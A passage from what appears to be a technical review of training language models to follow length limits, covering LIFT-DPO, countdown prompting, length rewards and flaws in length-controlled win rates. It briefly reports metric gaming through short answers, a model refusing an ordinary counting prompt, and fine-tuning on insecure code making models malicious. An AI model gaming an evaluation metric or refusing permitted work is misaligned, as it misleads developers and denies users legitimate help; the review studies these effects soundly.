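The design has two weaknesses. Chosen answers always break the limit and rejected answers always meet it, so a model could sometimes get the comparison right by recognizing a good answer instead of checking the limit. Adding limits that chosen answers meet and rejected answers break would remove this cue. The second comparison also rests on the debatable premise that a poor answer becomes better when it happens to satisfy a limit.

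Cai and colleagues tested the construction on reward models, using two sets of pairs. For the quality test, GPT-4o rewrote the answers so that the better one was longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. In the length test, the two answers in each pair had the same meaning, but only one met the stated limit. Guessing gives about 50% on either test. The table shows averages over the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four models were also trained on the original pairs.

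| Pairs added to the originals | Quality test | Length test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Binding limits, labels reversed | 57.6% | 89.7% |
| Binding limits, labels kept | 59.2% | 88.4% |
| Binding limits with the request itself removed | 56.9% | 88.7% |
| Response-conditioned comparisons | 71.0% | 88.1% |

Models learned the limits about as well when a placeholder replaced the request, so they did not need to understand the question. Cai and colleagues conclude that binding pairs teach length at the expense of quality, but the evidence for this is mixed. Of the 12 quality scores behind the three binding rows, six are higher than the same model's score without added pairs, and only two are more than two points lower, both from the Llama base model. The evidence is clearer that binding pairs leave the existing length bias in place, while response-conditioned comparisons reduce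 it.

A model can pass the length test without using the stated limit, because every limit falls between the two answers' lengths. A further experiment therefore varies the limit while keeping the answers fixed. If the preferred answer had 90 words and the other 180, the limits would be 70, 80, 90, 120, 150, 180, 190 and 200. The gap between the two answers' scores should rise when only the shorter answer fits and return to its starting value once both fit. The response-conditioned model behaved this way. With LIFT-plus, the gap rose and fell but did not return to its starting value.

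That result may not be a failure of LIFT, because the LIFT-plus model in the comparison may have been trained without non-binding pairs. On three of the four models that appear in both sets of results, its length scores are identical to those for the reversed binding pairs alone. If the training data was the same, the experiment shows only the effect of leaving out the non-binding half.

Training also needs both halves of the response-conditioned comparisons. With only one half, the quality score returned to roughly that of an ordinary reward model, and the length score fell to between 33% and 46%, which is worse than guessing.

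### Fitting the comparisons into DPO

DPO needs an extra step to use these comparisons, because the prompt term that normally cancels out of its loss does not cancel when the two prompts differ. Cai and colleagues therefore repeat the derivation with the roles exchanged, treating the prompt as something the model predicts from the answer. The leftover term now depends only on the answer and cancels again. Bayes' rule then turns the result into the probability of the prompt and answer together, which a language model can calculate by scoring both as one text. For the chosen answer, the loss is

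$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_1,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1,y_w)}\right)$$

The answer contributes the same number of tokens to both sides, which removes the advantage that longer answers can get from the sum in ordinary DPO. But the sums now include the prompt's tokens. Training therefore partly makes the limit sentence less probable in the first kind of comparison and more probable in the second, which doesn't improve the answers. Cai and colleagues also train on the original pairs, which still skew toward longer answers and have sums over unequal numbers of tokens.

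## Training with length limits and testing whether they are kept

LIFT leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so developers can train on length-instructed pairs as they would on any other preference pairs. They can then test whether the model keeps to length limits and still answers well. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports the main experiments. Later work has tried to control length more strictly by prompting models to count their words and by basing rewards on measured length.

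### The training recipe

The researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used two versions of each, a base model that can only continue text and a Chat or Instruct model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned all four models on the chosen answers of the 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs, then ran DPO on those pairs and the 5,954 length-instructed ones, 9,154 pairs in all. Running DPO on this combined set is called LIFT-DPO. For comparison, they ran standard DPO on the 3,200 original pairs alone.

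The training runs used a β of 0.1, batches of 16 pairs and learning rates ranging from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. The Llama 2 runs lasted up to 2,000 steps and the Llama 3 runs up to 20 passes through the data. In 2,000 steps, the standard run uses each original pair ten times, while the run on the larger mixture uses each pair only 3.5 times, so the two runs differ in repetition as well as in content.

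The best stopping point may come early, so the researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and at the end of each pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo then judged each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts, with and without a length limit. Without a limit, it compared them with the previous checkpoint's answers. With a limit, it compared them with a strong model's answers of exactly the permitted length. Training stopped when the average of the two win rates fell.

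Evaluating checkpoints on both ordinary prompts and prompts with a length limit guards against a model that obeys limits but has become worse at ordinary requests. However, averaging the two win rates can stop training while the model is still improving, because only the ordinary win rate is measured against the previous checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint beats its predecessor on 60% of ordinary prompts and wins on 10% of prompts with a limit, for an average of 35%. If the next checkpoint scores 55% and 12%, it has improved on both kinds of prompt, but the average falls to 33.5% and training stops.

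### Two tests with stated limits

The researchers built two tests by adding LIFT's template sentence to the prompts of existing benchmarks. AlpacaEval-LI (LI stands for length-instructed) has 802 prompts, because three of AlpacaEval's 805 already specified a length. MT-Bench-LI uses the opening question of each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations three times, with one length limit each time, which gives 240 prompts. Some questions have the same limit more than once.

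The limits are based on answers to the original prompts from three strong models of the time: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. On AlpacaEval-LI, the limit for each prompt is the word count of the shortest of the three answers, and that answer is also the baseline the tested model must beat. This makes the limit demanding, but a strong model has already given a reasonable answer within it.

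LIFT's word counter turns each double quotation mark into a two-character symbol and counts it as a word, so putting a phrase in quotation marks adds two words. The same counter set the limits, so these errors should largely even out, but they can change the result when a response is close to its limit.

The scoring rule is strict. An answer that exceeds the limit by even one word loses automatically. If the answer fits, GPT-4 compares it with the baseline answer, seeing only the original request and not the limit. The win rate therefore depends directly on the violation rate, the share of answers that exceed the limit:

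$$\text{win rate} = (1 - \text{violation rate}) \times \text{win rate among answers within the limit}$$

A model that breaks 60% of the limits cannot win more than 40% of the comparisons, however good its answers are. Its win rate can also rise sharply without any improvement in its writing, because more of its answers stay within the limits.

The rule does not remove the judge's preference for longer answers either. On AlpacaEval-LI, the baseline is exactly as long as the limit allows, so every answer that reaches the judge is no longer than the baseline. A good answer that uses half the permitted words may lose because it is short, so a model may score better by writing close to the limit.

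### What LIFT-DPO changed

The table gives the AlpacaEval-LI results in percent. The violation rates before training are for the models as Meta released them.

| Starting model | Violations before training | Violations, DPO | Violations, LIFT-DPO | Wins, DPO | Wins, LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base | 62.6 | 65.8 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 13.6 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 28.2 | 15.1 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
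| Llama3-8B-Base | 71.6 | 58.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.0 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 25.1 | 25.6 |

The two base models seem to have ignored the limits after standard DPO. Llama2-70B-Base exceeded the test's word limits in 60.7% of its answers when the prompts did not state them and in 65.8% when they did. After LIFT-DPO, the same model shortened its answers on request, exceeding the limits in 65.7% of answers when the prompts did not state them and in 7.1% when they did.

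Nearly all of the gain in wins comes from the drop in violations. Dividing the overall win rate by the share of answers within the limit gives the win rate among those answers. For Llama2-70B-Base, this rate was 13.5% after DPO and 14.6% after LIFT-DPO, although the overall win rate tripled. For Llama3-8B-Base, the rate within the limit stayed at about 12%. The comparison is rough, because the few answers that the DPO models kept within the limit may come from prompts with generous limits. Still, it suggests that LIFT taught the models to respect the limit but had little effect on the quality of their answers.

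Llama3-8B-Instruct had little to gain on this test because Meta had already trained it to follow length instructions. Its answers exceeded the test's word limits 88.6% of the time when the prompt did not state them and only 7.0% of the time when it did. After standard DPO, the model exceeded the limit on about 57 of the 802 prompts, and after LIFT-DPO on 25. Even if LIFT-DPO had removed every violation, the win rate would have risen only from 25.1% to about 27%, assuming that the newly qualifying answers won as often as the others. The actual rise was half a point, or four prompts, and could be chance.

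The model had more room to improve on MT-Bench-LI, where its violation rate was 21.3% after standard DPO. LIFT-DPO lowered the rate to 10.8% and raised the win rate from 20.0% to 26.3%. The other three models' violation rates fell from 24–61% to 7–14%.

LIFT-DPO also made Llama3-8B-Instruct write longer answers under the same limits, averaging 161 words on AlpacaEval-LI compared with 143 after standard DPO. The training pairs may be the cause, since many of the winning answers end just under a non-binding limit. Checkpoint selection may also have favored longer answers, since the competing answers on length-limited prompts always used the full length allowed.

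### Limits tighter than those in training

The researchers then tightened the limits in steps, down to a tenth of their original size. At a tenth, nearly all AlpacaEval-LI limits are below 50 words, but most limits in the training data are between 50 and 300. The violation rate for the LIFT-DPO version of Llama2-70B-Base stayed below 10% throughout, and the rates for standard DPO and R-DPO climbed to almost 100%. On MT-Bench-LI, the LIFT-DPO model's rate stayed below 20%, while the other two exceeded 80% once the limits fell below six-tenths of their original size.

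The model had therefore learned to adjust its answers to limits much tighter than most of those in its training data. A printed example from the LIFT version of Llama3-8B-Instruct is consistent with this. When asked for help with handwriting in at most 20, 40 and 80 words, it gave answers of 12, 31 and 70 words.

But the test with scaled limits measures only violations, so any sufficiently short answer passes. The 12-word answer to the handwriting question says the model would be happy to help but gives no advice, although a tip or two would fit in 20 words.

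The test also doesn't show whether the model can keep to limits longer than those in training, meet minimum lengths or follow other phrasings, because every prompt used the same template sentence. A limit of 2,000 words could be harder to keep than one of 20, since the model has to keep track of its length over a much longer response.

When the researchers varied the stated length limits for the LIFT version of Llama3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval moved between 23% and 29%. They take this as a sign that the metric can still be manipulated. The choice of limit therefore affects how good the answers look, even after the correction for length.

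### Making the model count as it writes

If the user needs an exact length, or has no access to the model's weights, a prompt can make the model keep a visible count. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, August 2025) describes a prompt that tells the model to write a number before each word, counting down from the target to zero. A program removes the numbers afterwards. The model doesn't have to track its word count internally, because the last number it wrote gives the count.

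The numbers are written out because models count poorly without them. Xie and Lee asked 11 models how many words a sentence contained. The models were right at least 95% of the time for sentences of one or two words, but on average less than 20% of the time for ten-word sentences.

They tested the prompt on MT-Bench-LI, treating each limit as an exact target and merging duplicate limits, which left 175 prompts. Their abstract reports that GPT-4.1's strict compliance rose from below 30% to above 95%, but their results table for this test shows a rise from 9.7% to 74.9%. The abstract's figures are closer to those for a news-summarization test, where exact matches rose from 30.4% to 96.0%.

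Quality fell as accuracy improved, with a judge model's average score for GPT-4.1's answers dropping from 4.84 to 4.06 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. When the model first wrote a free draft and then rewrote it with the countdown, the score rose to 5.33 and exact matches fell to 66.9%. The model does both steps in a single response but has to write the answer twice.

A countdown can also fail badly. It raised the share of exact matches for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 2.3% to 40.6%, but it also raised the average error from 23 words to 464, so some answers must have missed by thousands of words. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers. Xie and Lee suspect that this happened because the countdown resembles a request to reveal the model's private reasoning.

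In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (November 2025) proposed a similar prompt, which has the model number each word of a draft and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. They tested it on summaries of one Amazon shareholder letter, at eight target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation from the target fell from 14.1% with the best ordinary prompt to 8.8%. The new prompts gave the best results for four of the six models, but Llama 3.1 70B was already within 3% with an ordinary prompt.

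On the story-writing task, ordinary prompts did better for five of the six models. Akinfaderin and colleagues infer that explicit counting works better for condensing a text than for inventing one. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one document and one story idea.

### Rewarding measured length

*LARFT* (March 2026) trains models with a reward for closeness to a target length instead of preference pairs. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The 8,732 training prompts have target lengths from 10 to 4,000 words, a much wider range than in LIFT.

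The method also trains the model to count the words in an answer it has just written. The model sees the answer with a question asking for its word count, and a program can supply the correct number. The weight of this exercise is highest at the start of training and falls to zero by the end.

LIFEBench scores how well a model hits a target length on a scale of 0 to 100. Training with both the length reward and the counting exercise raised Qwen2.5-7B from 53.8 to 80.6 and Llama-3.1-8B from 43.9 to 77.5. With the length reward alone, they reached 70.9 and 67.4. The counting exercise alone had almost no effect. For example, Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7. Learning to count finished text is not enough to teach a model to stop at the right place, but it makes the length reward more effective.

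Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples with length targets lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B to 30.1. *LARFT* suggests that this may be because the model saw only answers of the right length. In DPO pairs, the rejected answer provides a counterexample. *LARFT* did not compare its method with DPO or use AlpacaEval-LI or MT-Bench-LI, so its results do not show whether a length reward beats LIFT-DPO.

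The length reward had side effects on one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, dropped from 82.5% to 74.5%, and its IFEval score fell by 4.5 points. Training with the length reward but without the counting exercise lowered the GSM8K score about as much, so the reward is more likely the cause than the exercise. The text of *LARFT* gives the largest drop on the general knowledge and reasoning tests as 2.02 points, which does not match its table.

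### How well 2026 models keep to limits

In 2024, some of the strongest models often broke the length limits in AlpacaEval-LI. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo broke them in 49.3% of cases, GPT-4o in 39.0% and Claude 3 Opus in 37.0%. Published tests from 2026 show large differences between current models, but they use other kinds of limit, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved since 2024.

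The most recent large test is in *MA-Bench*, by Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (October 2026). They gave 20 models ten military planning exercises, each with ten to twelve documents to read, and asked for a brief of at most 3,000 words. The table shows how often some of the models exceeded the limit.

| Model | Briefs over the limit | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
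| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 30 | 2,392 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 2,090 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 30 | 3,034 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 of 50 | 2,811 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

Seven of the 20 models never exceeded the limit, and 11 exceeded it in more than half of their briefs. A model's maker and strength are poor predictors of whether it keeps to the limit, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a model in both groups. GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so it clearly responded to the limit. More reasoning did not help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which exceeded the limit in every brief at low, medium and high effort.

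Part of the difference may come from how each model balances the limit against the rest of the request. The prompt listed twelve steps of analysis, which are easier to cover in a brief that exceeds the limit. The scoring did little to discourage overlong briefs, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut each one at 3,000 words and graded what was left. Muse Spark 1.3 scored best despite exceeding the limit in 23 of its 30 briefs, all of which would have lost under AlpacaEval-LI's rule.

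Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 13 models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the plainest instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 hit the target 82.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off did so 62.7% of the time. Most misses were small, and the average error across 11 models was 0.7 words.

Models do much better when asked for a range of lengths than for an exact count. When asked for 8 to 12 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within the range every time, but it matched exact word counts only 58.3% of the time. Models can still miss a wider range. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), seven models that can read images were asked for critiques of 50 to 150 words. About 80% of the critiques were within the range, and the rest were too long.

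Compliance also depends on how the limit is phrased. When Zhan and colleagues replaced "Answer using exactly N words" with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", compliance fell from 49.5% to 28.9% across 11 models, and from 54.7% to 4.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Even a positively worded instruction lowered compliance by 18 points across nine models when it put the number at the end. A test with a single template, like AlpacaEval-LI, can therefore overstate how well a model will follow the same limit when users phrase it in their own words.

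### Short answers that still fail

A violation rate counts any answer that is short enough as a success, even if it is useless. The most common cause of useless short answers is a hard token limit, which can cut the model off mid-answer. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* limited critiques to 200 tokens, and between 21% and 92% of those by the three wordiest models broke off mid-sentence. The researchers identified these by their missing closing punctuation.

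A low ceiling on output length can hide a model's failure to follow length instructions. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) asked for answers of 15 tokens and cut them off at 20. The answers averaged 19.8 tokens, and 99% of them exceeded 15. A ceiling of 15 would have cut off nearly every answer and reduced the measured violation rate to zero. A developer testing whether a model obeys a limit should therefore set the ceiling well above that limit.

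Safety filters can have the same effect. In *MA-Bench*, a filter cut off nine of the 50 briefs by Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence, with no refusal message. The shortest output had 101 words, well within the 3,000-word limit.

A test that sets only a maximum length will pass outputs that are empty or nearly so. Zhan and colleagues found that about 10% of the outputs they saved from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no text, and that the outputs averaged under three words whether the target was 5 or 12. They could not rule out a fault in their program for collecting the answers, so they left the Gemini models out of their main results.

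Missing content is harder to detect because the answer looks finished. The handwriting reply ends with proper punctuation and keeps to its limit, but it does not help the user. Comparing answers with a complete answer of the permitted length, as AlpacaEval-LI does, should catch most such cases, since a judge has little reason to prefer an empty or evasive reply. A low win rate does not reveal the cause, so it helps to report the win rate among answers within the limit, the share of answers that end without punctuation, and the share that use less than, say, half of the permitted words.

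## Testing the effect on prompts that state no limit

Most prompts state no length limit, so a developer who uses length-instruction training also needs to know how it affects ordinary answers. A model trained to be brief on request might become less wordy on all prompts, or start leaving out useful detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tests this by running the four LIFT-DPO models and their standard DPO counterparts on the original AlpacaEval and MT-Bench prompts.

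### Answer length and win rates without a limit

The table gives the AlpacaEval results, with standard DPO first and LIFT-DPO second in each cell.

| Starting model | Average words | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base | 211 / 220 | 13.1% / 15.4% | 8.6% / 9.9% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 218 / 242 | 23.3% / 20.5% | 12.6% / 12.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 188 / 158 | 13.9% / 15.7% | 7.8% / 7.2% |
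| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 308 / 285 | 26.3% / 26.5% | 25.8% / 22.7% |

The two Llama 2 models wrote answers 4% and 11% longer after LIFT-DPO than after standard DPO, while the two Llama 3 models wrote answers 16% and 7% shorter.

The MT-Bench results are no more consistent. Llama2-70B-Base's answers averaged 189 words after standard DPO and 275 after LIFT-DPO, 46% more, but scored nearly the same (7.45 and 7.54 out of ten). The other three models' answers averaged 5 to 26 words shorter after LIFT-DPO, including those of Llama2-70B-Chat, which were longer on AlpacaEval. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so five answers with an extra 1,400 words each would account for Llama2-70B-Base's whole increase. Comparing medians would show whether this happened, but the published tables give only means.

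An earlier stage of training may affect the default length more than LIFT does. Llama2-70B-Chat, as Meta released it, averaged 296 words on AlpacaEval. It averaged 218 after fine-tuning on the chosen OpenAssistant answers and standard DPO. That 78-word drop is more than twice as large as any difference between DPO and LIFT-DPO in the table.

### The claim of no degradation

The table in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* shows two clear drops on standard prompts after LIFT-DPO. The length-controlled win rate of Llama2-70B-Chat is 2.8 points lower, and the raw win rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct is 3.1 points lower. The paper nevertheless reports "no performance degradation" on these prompts, and a survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), repeats the claim.

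For Llama2-70B-Chat, the researchers cite only the raw win rate, which was 0.3 points higher. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, they acknowledge that the raw win rate was lower but point out that the length-controlled win rate was 0.2 points higher. Each of the four models improved on at least one measure, but no measure improved for all four.

The drops could still be chance, and so could the gains of 2.3 and 1.8 points for the two base models. If each of the 805 prompts counts as an independent win or loss, the difference between two win rates near 23% has a standard error of about two points. Averaged over the four models, the length-controlled win rate rose by 0.4 points and the raw win rate fell by 0.5. These averages rule out a large general loss of quality, but any one model could have lost several points.

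The raw and length-corrected scores probably disagree because judges prefer long answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote shorter answers and won less often, but correcting for length restored its score. Llama2-70B-Chat wrote longer answers without winning more often, so the correction lowered its score.

LIFT therefore gives a developer control over length on request, with no consistent change in the length of ordinary answers.

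### Why ordinary answers may keep their length

The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the pairs without a limit kept their skew, so the model could learn to be brief only when the prompt includes the added sentence.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found this kind of separation in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. On other prompts, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then trained a new model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. Without that instruction, the new model reliably answered in French, the language of the examples that had no instruction. When they put the instruction on the French examples instead, the model answered in Spanish.

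The wording of the instruction also mattered. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which tends to make them malicious on unrelated topics. An instruction that described the bad behavior prevented most of this, while an irrelevant one did not. LIFT's sentence, a request for a short answer, does describe the behavior it accompanies.

These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO, and the traits were languages and malice rather than length. The separation in those experiments was also almost complete, whereas LIFT changed average length on AlpacaEval by up to 16%. Some of the preference for brevity may therefore have spread to ordinary prompts. The shorter answer wins 58% of the time over the whole LIFT mixture, and the Llama 3 models, whose answers got shorter, could train for up to 20 passes through the data, while the Llama 2 models stopped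 after at most 3.5. But the two families differ in many other ways, and the choice of checkpoint could also have shifted the lengths.

### An experiment to test the explanation

A direct test would change the ordinary pairs and keep the length-instructed ones, using four runs from the same starting model. If the explanation is right, the runs should turn out as follows.

| Pairs without a limit | Length-instructed pairs | Ordinary answers | Stated limits |
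|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Long | Often broken |
| Skewed | Included | Equally long | Mostly kept |
| Balanced | None | Shorter | Often broken |
| Balanced | Included | As short as in the third run | Mostly kept |

With the OpenAssistant data, balancing leaves 2,389 of the 3,200 ordinary pairs. The length-instructed pairs should still come from the full set, so that only the ordinary pairs change. Another run on a random 2,389 ordinary pairs would show the effect of having less data. Each setting needs runs with several random seeds, because a single run is not enough to distinguish a 10% change in length from ordinary variation between runs.

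*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports no run with length-balanced ordinary pairs, and no later publication is known to include one. Without such a run, a developer can only infer that the effects of the two data repairs add together.

Meanwhile, a developer can put a length limit in the system prompt, so that every request states one. This uses the control that LIFT has been shown to provide. But a single limit for all requests is as crude as a single target length, and the training data may encourage the model to write up to that limit.

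### Weaknesses of the length-controlled win rate

The length-controlled win rate is the usual check on whether a model's ordinary answers improved or merely grew. It remains in use: *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, reports it by the official procedure. Dubois and colleagues fit the following probability that the tested model *m* beats the baseline *b* on prompt *x*:

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

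The θ terms stand for the overall strength of the models, γ for the difficulty of the prompt, and ψ for how much difficulty matters to each model. The middle term is the effect of length, which the correction sets to zero, and *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, extra words barely change the middle term once the length difference is large.

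The strength of the correction, φ, is fitted separately for each model and can determine which one scores higher. For Llama2-70B-Chat, the correction adds roughly 0.75 to the log-odds of a win after standard DPO and 0.55 after LIFT-DPO. The raw win rates are almost equal, so the whole fall in the corrected win rate, from 23.3% to 20.5%, comes from the difference in corrections.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* how much the score can change when only length changes. They asked the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline for answers in five length ranges. The baseline's own answers averaged 364 words.

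| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction removes much of the raw win rate's rise with length, but one model's score still ranges from 36% to 54%. The low score in the last row may come from the regression itself. When nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, the length term is almost constant, so the regression can barely separate the effect of length from a difference in model strength.

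The LIFT version of Llama3-8B-Instruct shows a smaller case of the same problem, with scores ranging from 23% to 29% depending on the stated limit. At the best limit, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a larger commercial model. It scored 26.5% without a limit, so stating the right one adds two or three points without further training. Most of the differences between standard DPO and LIFT-DPO in the AlpacaEval table are no larger than that.

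A model can also raise its corrected win rate by giving very short answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Dubois and colleagues shortened the answers deliberately, but a model that answers hard prompts badly and briefly could gain the same way by accident.

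The main evidence for the metric is that it agrees more closely with Chatbot Arena's ranking than the raw win rate does. That comparison covers 38 models, and the improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). It also involves different models, whereas a developer testing LIFT compares two versions of one model whose responses differ in length.

Hu and colleagues checked the length-controlled win rate against human votes on individual models. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, people preferred its answers over the baseline's in 10.8% of comparisons. The raw win rate was 16.0% and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. For detailed answers, the human win rate was 61.6% and the length-controlled rate was 54.1%. For concise answers from Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, the length-controlled rate was also higher than the human rate, by 20 and 22 points.

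Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate has inherent problems, but its gap from the voters' judgments is not simply an error. The metric estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, while the voters judged the answers as written. Human raters also tend to favor longer answers. Still, users receive the answers as written, so a good length-controlled score does not show that they will like a model's shorter default answers.

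### Comparing answers at matched length

Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, uses the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers as references. It compares a 300-word answer from the tested model with the reference from the 200–400 range, and a 500-word answer with the one from the 400–600 range. GPT-4 Turbo then judges as usual.

They used it to test Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The table gives the win rates, with the gain in points in brackets.

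| Model size | AlpacaEval | AdapAlpaca | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60%, 8.33% (4.73) | 5.84%, 9.04% (3.20) | 204, 283 |
| 13B | 4.35%, 10.82% (6.47) | 8.07%, 13.17% (5.10) | 193, 277 |
| 70B | 7.34%, 15.67% (8.33) | 10.94%, 17.90% (6.96) | 184, 267 |

DPO improved the models at matched length too, but by less. Measured in percentage points, the gain shrank by 16% for the largest model and by 32% for the smallest. These figures understate the change because the AdapAlpaca win rates start higher. In log-odds, the gain shrank by about a third for the largest model and by nearly half for the other two.

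The matching is loose, which may exaggerate the shrinkage. References average 146 words in the lowest range and 355 in the next, so a 190-word answer is usually compared with a shorter reference and a 210-word answer with a longer one. DPO raised the average length of the Tülu 2 models' answers from about 200 words or fewer to well above 200, so many of their answers probably moved out of the lowest range and were compared with much longer references. Narrower ranges would fix this but would require more reference answers.

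The same boundary would affect a test of LIFT, since three of its four models average between 158 and 242 words. Hu and colleagues note that the method assumes an answer can keep its quality when its length changes, and that GPT-4 both writes and judges the references. Matched comparison also does not measure whether a reply's length is sensible. If a user asks for a date, a 500-word reply is compared with a 500-word reference and can win.

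### Lengths by prompt type and human checks

A developer can check whether a model chooses suitable lengths by counting words separately for each kind of prompt. Suppose half the prompts are simple factual questions and half ask for essays. A model that writes 40 words for each factual question and 400 for each essay averages 220 words. A model that writes 120 and 320 words has the same average, but it pads the factual answers and shortens the essays. A developer cannot tell from LIFT-DPO's average lengths which of these patterns it follows.

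The effect may differ between kinds of prompt. On MT-Bench, LIFT-DPO lowered Llama2-70B-Base's score for mathematics, coding and reasoning from 5.30 to 4.77 and raised its score for the other categories from 8.74 to 9.21, while the overall score barely changed. MT-Bench has so few questions that this split may be noise, but a developer would want to know whether the extra 86 words per answer went to the essays or to the mathematics.

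AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five collections, so results can be roughly broken down by source. One collection, with 188 prompts, comes from Open Assistant, which also supplied LIFT's training pairs. Results on the other 617 would be better evidence of how the default length carries over to unfamiliar requests.

Human checks remain the best guide to whether the default length suits users. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry and divided the 805 prompts into eight parts. Five people judged each part, comparing two answers side by side in random order. At matched length, their verdicts were within about one point of GPT-4 Turbo's, so a language-model judge may be adequate for that comparison. A vote between two answers does not record whether either is the right length, so a study could also ask reviewers to rate each answer as too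 short, too long or about right.

### Transfer from training on explicit constraints

Research on other kinds of constraint, mostly with reinforcement learning, has found mixed effects on ordinary prompts. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO and trained it further on prompts with constraints that a program can check, rewarding it only for meeting them. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

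GPT-4.1 also rated answers to constrained prompts without access to the constraints, and it rated the untrained model's answers higher. In one extreme case, the prompt combined a mathematics problem about a flower shop with a list of required words and a minimum length of 972 words. The trained model kept repeating the required words and never solved the problem.

Adding a reward for general quality reversed most of the damage, with an AlpacaEval score of 31.6, though IFEval reached only 86.1%. The ordinary pairs in LIFT's mixture may have a similar effect, since the model still learns to give good answers from them while it learns to follow length limits from the other pairs.

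Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, found no such general loss. Their 22,000 training prompts carried about six constraints each, including length limits. A program checked the countable constraints, and a reasoning model judged style and content. AlpacaEval scores rose from 7.9 to 22.0 for a Tülu 3 model that had received no preference training, and fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5, for a small reasoning model.

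The different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement. A model without preference training can gain a lot from almost any reward for good answers, while one that has already had DPO can lose what it learned. Peng and colleagues also judged content, which a program that counts words cannot do. Their rise may partly reflect longer answers, because they appear to use a different version of the score from Pyatkin and colleagues. They give the starting model 7.9, while Pyatkin and colleagues give the same model 12.4.

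Transfer to unfamiliar constraints is also limited. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, a test of 58 constraints that IFEval lacks, such as writing two statements for every question. The Tülu 3 model that scored 81.1% on IFEval scored 25.5% on IFBench, and their training raised the IFBench score to 44.6%. Leaving length constraints out of the training data lowered IFEval scores much more than leaving out formatting or capitalization constraints, so a model does not seem to learn length control from other constraints.

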